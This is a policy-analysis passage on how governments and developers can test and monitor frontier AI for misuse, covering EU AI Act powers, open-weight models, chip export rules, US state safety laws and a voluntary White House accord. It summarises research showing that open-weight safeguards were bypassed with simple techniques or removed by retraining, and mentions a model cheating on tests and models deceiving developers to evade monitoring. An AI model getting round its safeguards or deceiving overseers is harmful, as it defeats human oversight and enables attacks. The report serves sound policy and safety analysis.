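Having its own copies would help a government use the models for its own defence, which is Grimm's main concern, although Washington could still block the next update. It would help less with testing before release, since he thinks the copies might arrive a couple of weeks after everyone else gets the models. It wouldn't help with watching for misuse, because a copy in Berlin would hold no record of what people ask the one in California.

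### The European Commission's power to evaluate

The European Union has instead made access a legal obligation. The AI Act's enforcement provisions for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as Enterprise DNA, a training company, notes in an overview of AI policy.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model to check whether a company is meeting its duties when the company's documents don't settle the question. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious EU-wide risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can request access through the model's API or by other technical means, including source code, but it must give its reasons and a deadline. It can fine a company that refuses.

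So the Commission has the kind of published procedure that Washington lacked in June. But it isn't guaranteed early access to models, because the Act doesn't give it a fixed testing period before each release. It also has little power over a model that a developer keeps out of Europe, as Anthropic would have done with Mythos 5 if it had followed Lutnick's terms strictly.

The Commission can also request documents and other information to check that a company is complying. These requests might cover figures on how often the company detects misuse, and perhaps how its monitoring works. They probably can't be used to demand a continuous feed of customers' prompts.

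It is unclear whether the Commission has evaluated any model under this power yet. It has had only a few months to request documents, find them inadequate and organise a technical evaluation. Staffing may also slow it down. Grimm says the EU's AI Office, which would do much of the work, has some excellent people but rigid pay scales and a hiring process that takes months.

The European Commission would have a harder time getting access to an American model if the US government objected. For example, the US might again bar foreign nationals from using a model that was already on sale in Europe. If the Commission asked to examine that model, the developer could face a European fine for refusing and an American penalty for agreeing. It would probably obey the US government, which can shut down its business at home. The Commission could then fine the developer but would still be unable to test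 the model.

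## Open-weight models, which no developer can watch

A government can download and test an open-weight model without the consent of its developer or another government. Watching how people use the model is much harder, because publishing the weights removes most of what a developer uses to catch misuse.

### What publication takes away

If the GTG-1002 group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would have had no prompts to search, no accounts to ban and no list of targets to warn.

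Someone who runs a downloaded copy can also leave out the classifiers that developers run alongside closed models. The only safeguards left are then the ones the developer trained into the model, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

The developer also cannot withdraw the model and bring it back with a new classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

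Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, seems to have taken this seriously with GLM-5.3, its strongest model for hacking. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks to finish security checks, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. It also promised to screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but it can enforce these measures only on its own service, not when people run the model on their own computers.

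### How long built-in safeguards last

Refusal training appears to be a weak safeguard for open-weight models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, says that anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers rarely needed to do so. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got round this by asking again.

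GLM-5.3 came out later, with more attention to safeguards, but did little better. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic and bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic also made an altered copy with weaker refusals that could still do most of its normal work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, puts the cost of removing the safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

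A model can resist trick prompts fairly well and still be easy to alter. NIST (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the previous version, was potentially harder to trick than the other Chinese open models the agency had evaluated, but added that users who host a model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

A developer could instead try to release a model that never learned the dangerous skill. In *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, Leicht urges supporters of open models to fund research into separating dangerous abilities from general ones, so that nobody can easily train the dangerous ones back in. He also wants tests of whether the separation holds.

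GLM-5.3 suggests that this would be hard to do for hacking. Z.ai says it built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and added the hacking skill through further training. Japan's AI Safety Institute then found that the new model was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If further training can add that much skill, a well-funded group could probably restore a skill that a developer had left out, though Colin, the intruder imagined earlier, probably couldn't. The approach may also suit biology better than hacking, because a model without knowledge of how software breaks isn't much use for fixing it.

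### How far open models trail closed ones

If safeguards don't last, it matters a great deal how soon an open model can match today's best closed ones. UK AISI measured this lag in July by pairing each open model with a closed model of similar capability and comparing their release dates.

The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from those suited to a technical beginner to those that usually require ten years' experience. It also ran the models through a simulated attack on a company network, usually ten times each. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

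UK AISI concluded that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. The newer estimate understates how far V4-Pro trailed, because in the simulated attack it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking when it was released.

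UK AISI puts less weight on the simulated attack because it has few simulated networks and a model that knows how to hack may still stall through bad planning. The network also has no defenders. The testers didn't tune their set-up to the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

The institute also warns that its result covers only hacking, so it doesn't show that open models are 4 to 7 months behind at helping someone make a pathogen. IFP says the US government needs more expertise to answer questions such as at what point open-weight models become an unacceptable biological risk.

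Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on this index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found a longer gap for hacking alone in October, even with the newer GLM-5.3.

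| Measurement | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Lee and Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These figures depend heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests might overstate the gap, because testers often reach Chinese models through outside providers to keep their questions secret, and those providers may serve a worse version.

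The gap can also close quickly for a single skill. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, asked Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so in about half the cases. Anthropic later ran GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark and counted 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and judged too dangerous for general release, completed 56. The gap on this test was between four and five months.

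Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if people worry about open ones, but its finding fits with others. The American centre called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. When the security company Irregular tested it on 13 attack scenarios, the model refused none and completed three, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

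Irregular also found a reason to be cautious about tests of how well models find flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on code it remembered from training, which closed models also do. Memory can't fully explain GLM-5.3's ability, though, because Anthropic's researchers used it to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into a working attack.

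### What the gap gives defenders

Suppose a closed model that is unusually good at finding software flaws comes out on 1 January. If UK AISI's range holds, an open model with the same ability will arrive between early May and early August. A firm that makes hospital software gets access to the closed model on 1 February and spends six weeks finding and fixing flaws. Hospitals take another two months to install the update, finishing in mid-May.

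If the gap is seven months, the hospitals are ready about eleven weeks before attackers can use the open model. If it is four months, attackers can use the model against them for two weeks before they are ready. An ordinary repair therefore takes about as long as the gap, and a slow hospital could still be unprepared after seven months.

The calculation also assumes that the firm gets access to the closed model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A firm outside that group benefited only from what others fixed. It would get a comparable model to check its own code on the same day as the attackers.

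Another closed model will bring a new deadline, so defenders can't prepare for just one. That favours measures that protect against flaws nobody has found yet, such as keeping payroll records on a separate network, over rushing to patch each flaw as it is found. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has likewise urged organisations to invest in basic security.

### Testing at release

Defenders can use government testing to estimate how much time they have left. In May, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software development, maths, science and abstract reasoning, and judged it to be about eight months behind the leading American models. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5 in private tests. V4 Pro came close to the best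 models only in maths.

CAISI also concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points to an independent index in which the gap stayed fairly constant. CAISI's choice of tests could explain some of the difference without any bias. UK AISI, for example, found a gap of only five months for the same model on short hacking tasks, but more than seven in the simulated attack. The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2, since CAISI also found its hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's.

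Such tests usually come too late to influence a release. Kimi K3 was nearly an exception. Moonshot launched it as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the two institutes reported that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and that it had completed the simulated network attack in one of ten tries. That left at most four days to act on the findings before the weights were due, but neither institute had the power to delay the release.

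The White House has also left open-weight models out of its framework for testing models before release. On 4 August it told American companies that the framework wouldn't cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The framework is voluntary, so Z.ai could have declined anyway. But the reported definition of a covered model includes only closed ones, which would also exclude American developers who publish their weights and might have agreed to a test.

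The halt in publication that began in June affected open models less than closed ones. NIST still published its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July and on Kimi K3 on 23 July, and CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reported in November that CAISI had released no regular assessments since August, which is hard to reconcile with the GLM-5.3 assessment.

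The public mainly lost separate assessments of new closed models. This also makes it harder to plan for open models, because the best forecast of what an open model will be able to do next spring is what a closed model can do now. A hospital that reads only about the open model GLM-5.3 learns what attackers already have, but not what they are likely to have next.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

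A hosting site such as Hugging Face can't see how people use the models they download, but it can remove a model or an altered version with weaker safeguards. Removing GLM-5.2 from one site would do little more than inconvenience people who don't yet have a copy. The model has a permissive licence, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, so people who have downloaded it can lawfully pass it on.

It can be hard even to identify which model is being used. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies widely use Chinese open models but that much of this use is hard to track, because a developer can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. For a while, OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, offered a popular model called Ox Alpha without naming its maker. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai later confirmed Ox Alpha was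 GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of the company's main model.

Cloud companies that run open models for their customers receive the prompts, so they could use classifiers and account bans as developers of closed models do. But many legitimate customers choose open models partly because they can host them privately, so that no one else can read their data.

The White House discussed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. It dropped the idea because officials feared it would stifle innovation. Hosts might have watched their customers more closely under the order. They might instead have stopped offering the models, and some customers would then have moved to foreign hosts or their own hardware.

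A company that only rents out chips can watch for unusual spending, but misuse can cost too little to prompt an investigation. UK AISI estimated that one long run through its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the Claude models they resembled.

### Chips and rented computing

On 16 November 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, released an interim rule on advanced chips that foreign customers use remotely. It took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if those customers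 are based elsewhere but their ultimate parent is in one of these countries.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts using them for such customers.

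These customer checks establish who owns the customer but not what the customer is doing. The threshold is also far too high to catch someone misusing a model. It is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which take up 744 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least ten chips, and in practice probably two servers with eight chips each. A Chinese hacking group could therefore rent enough hardware to run more than 40 copies without reaching the threshold. Colin could rent any amount, because he isn't a company with a Chinese parent.

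According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. If it works, Chinese developers will have less computing power to train the next GLM or Kimi, and defenders may get more time. That would help more than catching a few users, but it would not affect models already published.

It might not survive a challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Congress may settle the question. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised bill that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced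 chips to China and remote access to them. It also reports that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, which could reveal smuggling but not misuse.

### Private hardware and the victims

If a group owns its hardware, no hosting site or cloud company can watch what it does. Sixteen H100 chips would probably cost several hundred thousand dollars, which is too much for Colin but not for an intelligence agency or a successful extortion gang. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters and would fit on one eight-chip server. Anthropic's researchers used that version to turn two publicly known flaws into a working attack, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention.

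Smaller open models already run on ordinary computers. They are weaker than frontier models, but Leicht expects models on consumer hardware to eventually pose the risks that frontier models pose today, unless somebody intervenes.

For models on private hardware, governments have to rely on tests at release and reports from victims. The break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026 show how victims can help. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source AI tool, developed in China for security testing, that ran on a DeepSeek model.

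If the attacker used that model through DeepSeek's own service, the company should have had a record of the requests. If the attacker ran a private copy, the banks' systems may hold the only evidence outside the attacker's machines. That evidence wouldn't have helped the first bank, but investigators could use it to identify the tool and warn other banks, which is worth doing quickly when attacks come within days of each other.

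### The dispute over open release

UK AISI recognises that open-weight models have benefits as well as risks. People can adapt them, run them privately and rely on a version that the provider can't change or withdraw. Outside researchers can also study the models' internals, which some safety research requires, including some of the institute's own.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that open-weight models are good for AI's long-term development and help make it more secure. Z.ai says more specifically that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed developers shouldn't decide who gets them. Nvidia sells chips to people who run these models and Z.ai competes with the closed developers, but the argument has some support. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity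 AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 beat two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code at finding a common type of access flaw. Semgrep's own purpose-built system did better than all three.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, is more concerned about competition. He calls OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" that wants to eliminate open-source rivals. He has a point, since companies that can't afford the best closed models would lose an alternative if those rivals disappeared.

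Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. The House Homeland Security Committee worries about both hacking and dependence on China, and recommends building American alternatives. Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests.

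The defensive argument for open release is strongest where defenders can fix the flaws a model finds. An open release gives a volunteer maintainer and an attacker the same tool on the same day, and the maintainer can at least fix the code. But Anthropic's programme shows that defenders can get a head start without open release. If closed developers gave many more small teams early access, Z.ai's argument would be much weaker. Pathogens have no equivalent fix, so releasing a model that could really help someone make one would need a much stronger justification.

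The risk of releasing an open model also depends on what is already available. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, another open model of the same ability gives attackers little that they don't have. Blocking an American model at that level would harm research and competition while adding almost no safety. Defenders could gain several months, however, from blocking the first open model to reach a new level, even if another developer eventually published something similar.

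For now, that first model is likely to be Chinese, so a US government review couldn't stop its release. The Chinese government could, and it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, though perhaps for commercial reasons.

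## What laws and agreements require of companies and states

The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require large developers to assess the most serious risks, publish how they manage those risks and report serious incidents. None of these laws bans open-weight models or directly orders developers to read their users' prompts. The amount of monitoring that results depends largely on what each company promises in its own documents.

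### The duties side by side

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, was the first of the state laws. New York then rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to use most of the same definitions, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common regulatory model. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most duties fall on developers that earned over $500 million in the previous year.

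The EU's AI Act is broader but vaguer. Developers can show that they comply by following its Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that explains their duties in more detail. Meta refused to sign the Code when it came out.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; some duties from 2028 |
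| Covered developers | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Those with models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Closely follows California and New York |
| Risk assessment | Test models, then assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a risk framework, and a summary of assessments for each new model | Same | Same |
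| Use monitoring | Not named in the Act; the Code expects some | Only if the company's framework promises it | Same | Same, with an auditor to check |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If lives are in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Audits | No yearly audit; the Code often expects outside evaluators | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
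| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Open-weight models | No exemption if they pose systemic risk | No exemption | No exemption | Apparently no exemption |

The American fines are small relative to company revenue. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. The EU could fine a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion.

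California's SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers that pass its computing threshold to publish basic information about each model and report incidents. But the penalty clause in AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under that clause. New York's penalties have the same limit, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

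The American duties also fall on whoever trained the model, which isn't always the company that can see the prompts. On Bedrock, AWS keeps Fable 5 traffic and Anthropic receives none of it. If a Bedrock customer used Fable 5 to help make a nerve agent, California's SB 53 would require Anthropic to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. AWS might have the evidence on its servers, but SB 53 doesn't require AWS to look for it or to tell Anthropic.

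Misuse of open-weight models may go unrecorded. California counts making a model available for copying or modification as deploying it, so a developer has to publish its report by the time it releases the weights. Afterwards the developer must still report any incident it discovers, but it has few ways of discovering one. Someone who retrains a downloaded model seems to have no duties unless the retraining itself uses more than 10^26 operations.

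### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. It can be any of the following:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

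Misuse by customers would mostly have to qualify as a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as extortion "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

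The wording about oversight excludes a lot of hacking. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people stepped in at four to six critical points in each attempt. A lawyer could reasonably argue that this was meaningful human oversight, and then even a billion dollars of damage wouldn't have made it a reportable incident. An attack by Colin, the intruder imagined earlier, is even further from being reportable, because he directs it himself and a payroll system is worth much less than a billion dollars.

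Companies don't have to report failed attempts either. Suppose Anthropic's nuclear classifier flags a user who has been seeking help with a weapon for three weeks, an analyst concludes that the user is serious, and Anthropic bans the account. Neither state requires a report, because nobody has been harmed, even though the user can open an account with another developer that afternoon. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it applies only to what already qualifies as a critical safety incident.

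The legislatures could have required companies to report serious attempts at misuse without requiring a report of every ban. There is a reasonable case for a high threshold, because developers ban many accounts and a state office that received a notice about each one would soon stop reading them. But California itself found that incident reporting lets the government monitor the effects of AI after release. With a threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars, the government will learn mainly about events that the press has already reported.

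The EU's threshold is lower. Article 3 of the AI Act counts a single death as a serious incident, along with serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code gives signatories two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. It also requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks, one of which is "cyber offence", so the help a model gives to a human hacker counts as a risk to manage.

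### Whether anyone has to monitor use

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside evaluators. None of the ten topics is customer monitoring. The closest is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", which a developer could satisfy with a minimal plan.

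A more ambitious plan becomes binding, however. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a person will review every flagged conversation about biological weapons within one day, then cuts the review team, and the backlog grows to a month. The company has violated its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The same backlog would be much harder to punish if the company had promised only "appropriate monitoring", so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less.

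The company can also change its promise without anyone's approval, though it has to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and asks whether disclosure can adequately deal with catastrophic risk. Disclosure at least lets outsiders compare companies' monitoring plans and notice when one weakens, but it doesn't show them how much misuse the monitoring catches.

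California relies partly on employees to reveal when a company has broken its promise. A developer can't punish staff who work on critical-incident risk for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that the company has violated the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done in response. This could work well for the review team in the example, because its members would know about the backlog before anyone else.

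New York's rules on frameworks are nearly identical, but the law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add to them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says this office may impose further reporting requirements. It could perhaps ask for the dates of the first harmful request and the first alarm in each serious case, which are rarely published. It would probably find it harder to order a company to monitor its customers, because its extra powers concern reporting and publication.

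The EU comes closest to requiring use monitoring. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer whose model poses systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and keep track of serious incidents. A company probably could not do this for a popular chatbot without looking at how people use it. The Code is more explicit, committing signatories to "post-market monitoring". Its suggested methods include privacy-preserving logs and records of broken usage rules, and its possible safeguards include filtering inputs and outputs. Signatories must monitor what happens after release, but they can choose among the methods, and the Code does not specify how much traffic they must examine or how quickly.

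### Auditors in Illinois and California

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, because the earlier laws rely mainly on what developers write about themselves. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York.

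The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework, according to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. In the example above, an auditor could ask for the review team's records and find the month-long backlog. But the audit holds the company only to its own framework. If the team reviewed every flagged conversation on time, the company would pass that part of the audit even if its classifier missed half of the dangerous conversations.

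Illinois may not require companies to have a framework when its law first takes effect. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the law takes effect in two stages and appears to place both the framework and the audit in the second. The delay matters little for companies that already have a framework under SB 53.

California's two laws of September 2026 deal with AI auditors. SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an "independent verification organization", which the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what such an organisation must show. A developer may pay one at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

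The law doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor. This is explicit in the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Developers may still want an audit in case someone sues them. A court hearing a claim about harm from an AI model can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, though the audit doesn't decide the case.

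AB 1405 is stricter about who may audit AI. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and unregistered auditors may not perform covered audits from that date. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. The public will be able to report misconduct through the registry.

Illinois needs its first auditors at the start of 2028, the same day California's criteria are due and a year before California's registry has to open. The first audits will therefore probably happen before anyone has much experience judging AI auditors. Illinois could use California's criteria if they arrive early, but neither state has to wait for the other.

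### What governments have to do

The laws ask much less of governments than of companies:

| Law | Government's main duties | Source of money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Member states must give their AI authorities adequate funds and staff | National budgets |
| SB 53 | Receive and review incident reports; summarise them yearly from 2027; reconsider the law's definitions each year | None specified |
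| SB 813 | Set criteria for independent verifiers by 2028 | None specified |
| AB 1405 | Open a registry of auditors by 2029 | Auditors' fees |
| RAISE Act | Run an office that reviews reports; summarise them yearly from 2028 | Charges on large developers |
| SB 315 | Receive risk summaries, incident reports and audits | Unclear |

None of these laws requires a government to test a particular model or look for misuse. The European Commission may evaluate a model under the powers described earlier, but it doesn't have to. The EU's funding duty mostly covers national authorities that supervise AI products, not the Commission's AI Office, which handles the models. Congress could cut CAISI's budget to zero without breaking any of the laws in the table.

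SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. That part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

New York has the most secure funding arrangement. Large developers must pay assessments to cover the office's administrative costs (BillTrack50, 2026), so the office doesn't depend entirely on the state's annual budget. A developer that fails to register can also owe $1,000 a day plus the unpaid assessment (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, 2026). This money could pay for people to read reports and write rules, but whether it will pay for staff who can judge a company's monitoring depends on how much the office charges.

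The public will see little of what these offices receive. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and publish only anonymised totals. The states have good reason to hide details that would help an attacker. But so few companies train models above 10^26 operations that an anonymised summary may have to be very vague to keep readers from guessing which company it describes.

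California's emergency office may, but need not, pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities". Both states let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead, if the state approves one. No such standard is in force, but Lau and colleagues report that a pending bill in Congress would expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws.

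### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control.

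First, a company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

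The Accord's text goes further than SB 53. It calls for an outside auditor and a board committee, which California doesn't require, and its controls continue while the model is in use. Those controls could well include watching for customers who want help with a pathogen. But the Accord creates no legal duty or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

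A company that signed the Accord and ignored it could still be liable indirectly under California's SB 53, which forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a signatory announced that an outside auditor was checking its biological safeguards when it had none, California could treat the announcement as a violation. Failing to hire an auditor would not itself be a violation unless the company's own framework had promised one.

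The companies agreed on some dates when they met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December. CNA (2026) lists these:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor, and announces how it will put the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for the controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

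The deadline for naming auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards, so at first the auditors may have little to audit against. Two months is also little time to build a serious control system from nothing, though most signatories already have some of the parts. The early deadlines will mainly show whether the companies can name a team, an auditor and a committee.

The dated milestones barely address misuse. As the White House described it, the announcement due by 31 December concerns controls that keep models from accessing technical systems "in unexpected ways". Those controls respond to cases like the attack on Hugging Face, but a model that helps Colin because he asked is behaving as its user expected. The Accord's first layer is broad enough to cover him, but a company can meet the milestones without doing anything about people like him.

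No Chinese developer has signed either, nor have Microsoft or Amazon, whose clouds carry a lot of the traffic to other companies' models.

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Force's exact powers are unclear. It seems to be the task force that met the companies in December, and if so, its main known role is to follow up on the Accord and agree deadlines with them. This is useful because companies can easily postpone a voluntary promise that has no deadline. But the Force would need a way to inspect a company's controls to judge whether they work, and the December announcement doesn't provide one.

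### Britain's planned amendments

Britain has no counterpart to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It plans to add AI incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to tighten the rules for essential services such as energy, water and health care. As introduced, the bill would require the organisations it covers to notify a regulator of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours.

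On 12 October 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, announced amendments on AI-powered threats and loss of control. They would cover "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", reduce AI risks to essential services, and allow proper review of serious AI incidents. If the final text defines near misses broadly, British officials might be told when a user determined to get weapons is banned, which goes unreported in California.

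Infosecurity Magazine reported that many details were still undecided at the time, and it is unclear whether the government has published the wording since. One question is who would have to report. The original bill mainly covers organisations that run essential services and their suppliers. A hospital can report a break-in, but it usually can't tell whether the intruder used an AI model. The model's developer may know this but might not count as a supplier. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of the security company Manifold Security, said the regime's success would depend on whom it covers and how it defines "frontier" and "incident".

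### The Medicare portal as a test of reporting

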